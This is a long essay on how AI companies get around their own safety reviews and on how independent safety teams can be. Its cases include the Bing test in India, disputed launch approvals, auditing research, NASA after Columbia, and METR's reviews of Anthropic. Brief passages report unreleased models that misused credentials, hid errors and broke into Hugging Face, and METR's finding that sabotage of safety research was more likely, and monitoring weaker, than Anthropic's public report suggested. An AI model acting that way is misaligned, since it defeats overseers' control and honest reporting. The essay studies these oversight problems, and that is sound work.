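OpenAI's original GPT-4o, from May 2024, shows how hard it can be to classify a late submission. A source quoted in Windows Central said the company's leaders "planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners. According to Sun Journal, a member of its preparedness team acknowledged the tight schedule but said executives had agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. Staff also held dry runs and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

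The tests did take place, so this wasn't a full bypass. The fallback was a good idea because executives could have rejected the new version and still kept their launch date. But a party invitation is a sign that people already expect approval, and testers who know about the party will find it harder to report a problem.

Calling a launch a test can be reasonable too. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defending trying products on the public by saying "you have to get it out and test it with people". But users get the same unreviewed model whether the team calls it a test or a product, so the rule should depend on who can use the model and what it can do.

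Unwritten concerns leave the least evidence, as with the General Motors safety meetings where employees took no notes. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Those emails embarrassed OpenAI, which is why a manager might prefer to discuss such worries in person. A company can reduce the temptation by having reviewers record every objection, including spoken ones, and who answered it.

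### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. It said they had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and had used the process on GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 (article reposted by JL, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, he said, and he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did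 nothing to stop a wider rollout.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this. He said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The NZ Herald published the story with that denial. Shaw then reversed Microsoft's position, saying that "after more research" the company had found a "small flight", a limited trial that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

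OpenAI's statement was much more general. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

Microsoft has confirmed that the trial ran without review, but its statement doesn't settle whether the board failed to act once it knew. It is also unclear whether anyone meant to avoid the board. A Bing engineer might have thought that mixing in some results from a new model was an ordinary experiment. Microsoft described the rule a year after the test, and the rule may have been vaguer in 2022.

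Users had noticed problems early. In November 2022, a user in India complained that the chatbot "became rude" when it was compared to a robot (Fortune, 2023). Nobody has shown that this conversation involved the GPT-4 version. When journalists asked about such complaints in February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been true of the first tests, but the statement left out the later trial.

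If Microsoft's first denial was honest, its spokesman couldn't readily find out which model the company had given to users. A reviewer looking for bypasses would have had the same difficulty.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model hadn't posed a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She is right, because a company that tolerates a harmless bypass teaches its staff that the review is optional, and they may then skip it when a model is dangerous.

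Launches through a partner are hard to police because the developer may only be able to advise the partner. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before the public launch of Bing's chatbot, and that Microsoft launched it anyway. A developer has more control if it runs the model itself instead of handing over the weights, because it can then switch on the partner's access only after approval.

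The India test became public largely because Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which barred them from criticising the company. He was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop the clause.

### Approvals that didn't exist

A team can also avoid review by persuading others that the reviewers have already agreed, or that no review is needed. A book by the reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the India test.

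Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another case under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account didn't match Altman's, and she made sure the model went through the board.

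A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't show whose memory of these conversations was right. The episode still suggests the easy precaution of putting exemptions in writing, getting them directly from the person with the power to grant them, and showing directors the approvals themselves instead of an executive's summary.

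### Internal deployment as a gap in review

A team can get much of a model's value by using it inside the company, without applying for a release. Engineers use it to write code, researchers use it to run experiments, and after a few months so many people depend on it that withdrawing it would be disruptive. A reviewer who first hears about the model at that point has about as little influence as one who hears about a product the day before launch.

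Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research examined this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They argued that the most capable systems will probably work inside AI companies first, where outsiders can't see them, and may speed up the research that produces their successors. They worried mainly that people could lose control of such systems and that a company could quietly gain enormous power. They pointed out that in other dangerous fields, such as research on hazardous pathogens, rules apply long before anything reaches the public. They were arguing about future risk and didn't count how often internal use has gone wrong.

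In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of model misbehaviour during training and evaluation, including hidden errors and misused credentials. All six involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent any of them.

Staff can only bypass a review that was required, so the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in wasn't necessarily a bypass. To tell a bypass from a missing requirement, a company needs a rule for when internal use of a model requires review. It could require one when a model gets access to sensitive systems, or when more than, say, 100 employees can use it. A safety team can check both conditions from access records without waiting for anyone to request a review.

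### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

Bypassing AI rules is common in ordinary workplaces too. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 University of Melbourne survey led by Nicole Gillespie, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. More than half had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

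The university ran the survey with KPMG, which sells advice on AI, but most other figures on this subject come from companies selling software to detect the problem. People may not admit to breaking rules, so the true share could be higher. But only about two in five employees said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI, so some respondents may have been guessing at what was allowed.

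The survey shows that many ordinary employees will work around a rule when a useful tool is easy to open. But it covers all kinds of employers, and pasting a spreadsheet into a chatbot is very different from releasing a frontier model. Staff at an AI company have better tools than most employees and know more ways to get access to them.

### Why workers in a Chinese factory hid their methods

*The Transparency Paradox* (Ethan Bernstein, 2012) examines how workers hid their methods at a huge mobile-phone factory in China, where managers could see every production line across an open floor. Student researchers working undercover among them found that the workers had invented faster ways to do their tasks. When a manager came near, the workers switched back to the official method, because explaining a better one took time and could get them into trouble.

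Bernstein then curtained off four randomly chosen lines and left the others open for comparison. The curtained lines produced 10–15% more defect-free units per hour throughout the months-long experiment. Workers could try out ideas and help one another without performing for their managers.

Random selection makes this experiment much stronger evidence than a survey, though it covered four lines in one factory. It shows that close observation can cause people to hide their work, and that the hidden work may be an improvement. A safety team that investigates every early experiment may therefore see more behaviour that looks compliant and learn less.

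The factory could still count and test everything that came out from behind the curtain. An AI company can copy this by letting researchers try ideas privately inside a secure environment and checking whatever leaves it. This works only if nothing can get out of the environment unchecked. Unlike a faulty phone still on the production line, a model can do harm while it is being tested, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did.

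### Is the gate too slow, or enforcement too weak?

Product teams tend to see bypass as proof that review takes too long, while safety staff are more likely to conclude that nobody gets into trouble for skipping it. Both can be true, since a team deciding whether to skip review weighs the delay against the chance of being caught.

If teams skip review because the queue is long, they should do so more often as it grows. Many of the launches that skip review should be harmless, and most of those would pass a late review. The records may also include requests that teams started and abandoned. If teams skip review because enforcement is weak, the bypasses should be concentrated among launches that reviewers would probably refuse. The same managers should be involved repeatedly, and teams with quick access to a reviewer should skip review about as often as other teams.

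The board later approved the India test, so a quicker review might have prevented the bypass. But Kokotajlo said the safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and neither company has described any consequence for the people responsible. On the public evidence, weak enforcement seems the more likely explanation, though nobody has published how long the board took to answer requests.

A company can test what reduces bypassing by shortening the review queue for some product groups, chosen at random, and announcing regular searches for unreviewed launches in others. Suppose 20% of launches skip review at first. With 100 launches in each set of groups, a fall to 8% in one set would be fairly convincing, but a fall to 15% could easily be chance. The company should search equally hard in every group, because it will find more bypasses where it looks harder. It should also check whether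 teams are getting better at hiding unreviewed launches, which would make the announced searches seem more effective than they were.

### Estimating the bypass rate

The safety team can't find a bypass from review records alone, because a launch that skipped review isn't in them. It has to start from records that product teams create for other reasons, such as software release logs, lists of models in use, computing bills and customer contracts. It then looks for an approval for each launch, and checks that the approval came first and covers the version that launched and the audience that received it.

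Here is an invented example, limited to launches that the rules say need review:

| Launches that needed review | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Approved before launch | 170 |
| Approved only after launch | 10 |
| No review found | 20 |
| Total | 200 |

The bypass rate is 30 out of 200 launches, or 15%. Someone who looked only at the review files would see 180 approvals and no sign of trouble. The 10 late approvals count as bypasses because a review after launch can't have influenced the decision to launch, even if the product turned out to be safe.

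Release logs may also miss launches, particularly small trials and partners' products. The team can estimate how many with a second, independent search. Suppose it searches computing bills and finds 20 bypasses, 12 of which were among the 30 it already knew about. The search found 12 of the 30 known bypasses, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all bypasses, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two searches together found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered, and the bypass rate rises to 50 out of 220, or 23%.

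Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that a launch missing from one set of records is no more likely to be missing from the other. A team that deliberately hides a launch may keep it out of both, so the estimate is probably too low. The safety team should also have someone outside the product groups decide which launches needed review, since a generous list of exemptions can make the rate look excellent.

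### Remedies and what they cost

Speeding up the review removes the most sympathetic reason for working around it, but the company has to pay for more reviewers or accept shallower reviews. Faster reviews also do little to stop a team from avoiding the process when it expects a refusal.

A technical check is harder to bypass. The release system can block customer access to a model unless that exact version has a valid approval. This will sometimes block an urgent repair, so the company needs an emergency override, which should record who used it and trigger a review the next day. If teams use the override every week, it has become the normal way to release. The check also can't cover a partner's systems, and someone has to maintain it as the company finds new ways to release things.

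Searching for unreviewed launches makes teams that skip review more likely to be caught, but it takes up reviewers' time and, as Bernstein's experiment suggests, may encourage people to hide harmless work too. Searching records of what reached users is less intrusive than reading everybody's messages.

An amnesty lets teams report past bypasses without punishment. It can reveal launches that no search would find, and the safety team can then deal with any that are still dangerous. But a permanent amnesty would encourage teams to skip the review and report it later. A company could offer one for 30 days when it introduces a new rule, and afterwards give lighter penalties to people who come forward before anyone finds them. Staff who know about someone else's bypass also need a safe way to report it. OpenAI, for example, has an anonymous integrity hotline.

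Consequences should fall mainly on the managers who set the deadlines, because a junior engineer who skips a review is often doing what the manager wanted. The company might cut a manager's bonus or require a more senior executive to approve the group's next few launches. Heavy penalties give people who have already broken the rule more reason to hide it, so the company should penalize a manager far more for a hidden bypass than for one reported the next morning.

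## Whether helping to ship costs independence

Product teams have less reason to work around a safety team that helps them ship. But helping may also change how safety staff judge what they find, for three reasons. They may avoid upsetting the teams they help because they depend on those teams' goodwill. They may come to share those teams' goals and see a launch as their own success. And they may have to judge their own work, if they built the filter or test under review.

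Auditing is a good test case for the argument because auditors check the accounts of companies that pay them, and for years many also sold those companies other services.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined the quality of an audit as the chance, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounts and report it:

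quality = P(discovers the breach) × P(reports it, once discovered)

Discovery depends on skill, effort and access. Independence affects whether the auditor reports. Helping a product team may therefore raise the first factor while lowering the second, as in this invented example:

| Safety team | Discovers | Reports what it discovers | Discovers and reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its distance | 50% | 90% | 45% |
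| Works with the product team and loses some independence | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Works with the product team and loses a lot | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The averages could mislead, because people are most tempted to keep quiet about problems that would stop a launch. Suppose the helpful team reports 90% of the minor problems it finds but only 40% of the launch-stopping ones. It then finds and reports 72% of all minor problems and 32% of all launch-stopping ones, while the distant team finds and reports 45% of both. Anyone who only counted reports would probably prefer the helpful team.

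DeAngelo also argued that a large audit firm has less reason to hide one client's breach, because doing so would risk its reputation with all its other clients. A safety team inside a company has only one client, so it has no reputation with other clients to protect.

### Dependence on goodwill

The best evidence that dependence distorts reporting comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The others got an auditor chosen at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

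Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

Duflo and colleagues changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. Smoke measurements are also easier to make and repeat than judgements about whether a chatbot is too flattering, so the problem is probably worse for AI reviewers.

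A safety team depends on product teams more for access and cooperation than for fees. But the company lawyers who adjusted their advice to keep managers coming back depended on those managers in the same way.

### Shared goals

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued that most bias in auditing is unconscious. They gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half imagined that they worked for another company doing business with it. Those who imagined being the company's own auditors were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts.

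These auditors imagined a client for a few minutes, which is a much weaker influence than working beside a product team for months, but nobody could sue them for a wrong answer. If the bias is mostly unconscious, telling reviewers to be honest won't remove it, because they already think they are being honest.

Keeping safety staff away from product teams won't remove their financial interest in shipping if they own shares in the company, because they can still profit from launches they didn't work on.

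### Judging one's own work

An accounting firm that designs a company's accounting system and then audits the results is reviewing its own work. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year. US companies had just begun to publish what they paid their auditors for each kind of service, so researchers could check whether the other services were associated with worse audits.

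Studies conflict on whether auditors become less independent when they sell other services to the companies they audit. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which bought relatively more of these services made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits and were more likely to just meet or beat forecasts. Both can be signs that managers are making results look better than they are. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) controlled better for company performance and found no systematic evidence that buying these services compromised auditors' independence.

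DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between the fees auditors earned for other services and whether they warned that a struggling company might fail. This test is closer to DeAngelo's second factor, because clients hate such warnings.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Companies that paid their auditors to design financial systems didn't consistently have more restatements, which is evidence against the worry that auditors are less independent when they review their own work. Companies that bought more tax services had fewer restatements, perhaps because auditors learned about the business from the tax work. But companies that paid more for unspecified services had more restatements, so some kinds of help may still compromise independence.

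In 2002, while researchers still disagreed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling their audit clients several services, including bookkeeping, system design, valuation and internal auditing. Auditors could still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved it.

The ban is defensible even though the evidence is mixed, because an average over thousands of companies hardly changes if one audit in a thousand fails as badly as Enron's. Investors also can't see whether an auditor has stayed impartial, and an audit they don't trust is of little use to them. The ban cost companies fairly little, since they could buy their accounting systems from someone else.

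A similar ban would do more harm at an AI developer, because few people understand its newest model well enough to build protections for it. The developer could instead ban only some kinds of help, as the Act does. Safety staff could advise any product team, but if they built a filter, someone else would decide whether it was good enough.

### What NASA did after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers worried about the damage and asked for better pictures, but managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff attended the meetings but were passive, and depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

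The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Programme managers could still decide when to fly, but they couldn't waive a requirement in order to meet a deadline.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer. Michael Griffin, who took over the agency in 2005, then moved much of the authority to engineers at NASA's space centres. Their chain of command and funding stayed separate from those of the programmes they checked. This was less centralised than the board had wanted, but it put the engineers closer to the work.

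In June 2006, before Discovery's flight, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both declared the shuttle "no-go" because foam might again break off the tank. NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They didn't appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

They put an unwelcome judgement on record and kept their jobs, though their independence didn't give them the final decision. Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but it had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so that record can't be credited to the new authority alone.

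### The three lines model and the EU Code

Many companies separate helping from judging with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. Staff who make and sell products are responsible for the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists advise and monitor those staff. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

*Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applied the model to AI developers. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks, and risk and compliance staff would support and challenge them. An internal audit team would tell the board whether the arrangement worked. Schuett argued that this would expose risks that nobody was responsible for, and give the board information that hadn't passed through the executives it oversees.

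An AI safety team doesn't fit neatly into any one of these groups. Its members do product work when they build a filter, act as advisers when they recommend limits on a launch, and act something like auditors when they test the result. If the same few people do all three, they are reviewing their own work, even if the company formally follows the model.

Banks had widely adopted the three lines before 2008. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because responsibilities were blurred and control staff lacked the status to challenge bankers. Schuett also acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that the model works.

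The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a similar division. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for the most serious risks like this:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
| --- | --- |
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board |
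| Owning the risks | The heads of research and product |
| Supporting and monitoring the work on them | A chief risk officer |
| Giving assurance that the arrangements work | The head of internal audit |

Under the Code, the executive who supports and monitors risk management can't also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's arrangement in 2024, when its chief science officer also approved the training and release of its models. The Code still lets safety staff build things for product teams, and a company could comply even if a junior engineer tested a filter they had built.

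### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. All three did work that depended on cooperation. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can follow a model's written reasoning and was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's safety cases. Mikita Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

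On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They say that they followed the working norms of the time and weren't the source of a leak to the press. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone dismissed, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They mainly fear that their former colleagues will stop disagreeing openly and consulting outside experts.

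OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what each person had done. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

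Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company hasn't published its evidence. A developer needs rules about confidential material, since a careless message could help a competitor or a thief. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it is strange that an employee whose job was to talk to METR didn't know how he was allowed to do it.

The letter also says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. That was conscientious, but it left him to judge his own disclosures. If a second person had approved each disclosure, Balesni would have had a record to defend himself with, and OpenAI would have had a better chance of stopping anything it considered too sensitive.

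David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but it leaves the company with one fewer person willing to raise the next one.

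### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR doesn't work for Anthropic, but it faces a similar trade-off. It needs Anthropic's cooperation to learn anything important, and then has to be willing to embarrass the company.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

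A review that October covered the danger of models acting against the company's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading a private version of the company's report, which described worrying behaviour by its models and how the monitors had responded, they were convinced that sabotage of safety research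 was more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

Access helped METR discover problems. For its next assessment, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

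Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

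Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a company worried about speeding up other developers shouldn't publish instructions for faster AI research. But Anthropic could give the same reason if it were hiding something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which is the case.

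METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a threshold in the company's safety framework. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but hadn't doubled the pace. Its private report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

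METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, which suggests that its dependence on companies hadn't silenced it, but a less confident evaluator might have left the criticism out.

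Another disclosure is that Anthropic dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Outsiders could have learned from that check whether the company's safety staff get the resources they need.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under this arrangement, but it can demand redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them.

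Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

### Would a veto have protected anyone?

None of the three dismissed researchers is known to have had a veto, and having one might not have saved their jobs. A veto comes with a position, and the company chooses who holds that position. OpenAI's head of safety can veto a frontier training run, but if executives can replace the head of safety, they can look for someone who will approve the run.

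A veto may still make retaliation easier to recognise. If a company fires someone the day after they block a launch, colleagues will suspect retaliation. An adviser's firing is harder to connect to a particular decision, since advisers influence decisions through many conversations.

Rules about removal offer more direct protection. When a US public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with that account. EU law forbids a company from dismissing its data protection officer for doing the job, or giving that officer conflicting duties. An AI developer could adopt similar terms by requiring board approval to dismiss its head of safety and requiring the board to publish any disagreement about a launch.

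These rules would still allow dismissal for real misconduct, so the dispute would shift to whether the misconduct was real. An investigator chosen by the board's safety committee would be more credible than one chosen by the executives. Ordinary researchers need protection too. California's SB 53 protects some of them when they report to the authorities or to suitable people in the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

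### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects against | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate the builders from the judges | Self-review | The judges know less about the product |
| A protected budget and reporting line | Dependence on product teams | The team still depends on whoever sets the budget |
| Rotation of reviewers | Shared goals | New reviewers miss things |
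| Written dissent | Silence about known problems | Executives can ignore it |
| Outside testers | Shared goals and fear for one's job | The company controls their access |

A small team can separate builders from judges without creating two departments. The person who builds protections for the chatbot can judge the coding agent, and a colleague can do the reverse. The Gujarat experiment is another reason for the head of safety, not the product team, to make these assignments. Builders should still explain their work to the judge, so that the company keeps most of the knowledge they gained by helping.

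A protected budget keeps a safety team from depending on product teams, but it doesn't shield the team from pressure by senior leaders. NASA's engineers had separate funding, and Griffin could still overrule them. An AI safety team's budget should cover salaries and also computing power, which the team needs to test frontier models.

The evidence on rotation is less encouraging. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company, and found no evidence that they became more common in long relationships. New auditors may know too little about the company, or companies with something to hide may change auditors more often. As a compromise, US law requires audit firms to replace the lead partner every five years but lets the firm stay. A safety team could likewise change the lead reviewer after a few launches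 and keep a second reviewer who knows the product's history.

Written dissent takes very little effort, and it makes it harder for executives to say later that nobody warned them. It works best when recording objections is a routine part of every review, as it was for Scolese and O'Connor, because people then need less courage to object.

Outside testers are the only people on the list whose careers don't depend on the company, but how they are paid can change that. Anthropic says pooled funds or governments should eventually pay them. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to 春夏冬, which also reports the direct payments. Accenture will have much more to lose than METR if it publishes something Anthropic dislikes.

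## Choosing a mix and checking that it works

A safety lead can't put every gate, tool and safeguard in place at once, and not every danger needs them all. A veto makes sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but it would waste time if the only problem were a chatbot that apologises too much.

### Five questions about each kind of harm

The lead can start by listing the kinds of harm the company's products might do and answering five questions about each.

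| Question | Favours a gate | Favours a tool or default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How severe is the harm, and can the company reverse it? | Severe or permanent | Mild, and the company can fix it within days |
| How well can staff test for it? | Tests miss a lot, so people have to judge | A test catches nearly every case |
| How often do such launches happen? | A few times a year | Every day |
| How far do product interests diverge from safety? | The protection loses users or revenue | The product team suffers from the fault too |
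| What backing does the safety team have? | Executives will accept a delay | Nobody senior will defend a refusal |

When severity and frequency favor different approaches, the severity of the possible harm should usually decide whether to have a gate, and the frequency of launches should decide how it works. Suppose a company has 300 launches a year, any of which could cause severe harm. Reviewers can't study them all, but the release system can block every launch that hasn't passed a standard test. Reviewers can then focus on launches that fail and on unusual cases.

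Advice suits dangers that are too new for anyone to write a rule or a test. A safety researcher who attends a product team's design meetings can learn what the danger looks like, and after a few projects may know enough to write a test. But advice is too weak if the protection requires the product team to give something up, because the team can ignore the advice.

Help with biological weapons could cause severe and permanent harm, and the risk depends mostly on a few new models a year, so it calls for a gate before release. Product teams build on those models all the time, and a shared filter can protect whatever they build. Wrongly refusing harmless requests is a mild, frequent fault that is easy to count and that product teams also dislike, so an automatic test and an error budget are enough. Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot is harder to address, because staff can't test for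 it well and the company may earn more from attached users. A safety researcher should therefore join the design work early, and the safety team also needs the right to delay the launch.

A safety team is in the most difficult position when the harm is severe and executives don't back it. A gate that executives ignore is dangerous because people outside the company may believe it works. The lead should ask for one narrow gate covering a harm that no executive would want to defend in public, and should get any refusal in writing.

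### What to build first

Coverage comes first whatever the mix. One person can compile a first list of launches from release logs and computing bills.

A team with strong backing should then have the company write a gate for the most severe harms into its rules, since backing can fade. Next it should build the test that reviewers ask for most often and share it, so that product teams can find problems before the review. Once the test is reliable, the company can require products to pass it before release. Protections that most teams already use can become the default.

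A team with weak backing should begin with a tool that fixes something product teams already complain about. It can then cite the results when it asks to try a gate on one product. It should also have a plan for a wider gate ready, as Microsoft's security staff did for the Windows halt, because executives are most willing to approve one just after an accident.

### Three ways to use twelve people

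As an invented example, suppose 100 launches a year each have a serious problem. A safety team of twelve could assign everyone to reviews, assign everyone to tools that product teams may ignore, or split its staff evenly between the two.

| Strategy | Coverage | Detection | Effect | Launches influenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21 |
| Tools only | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 17 |
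| Both | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32 |

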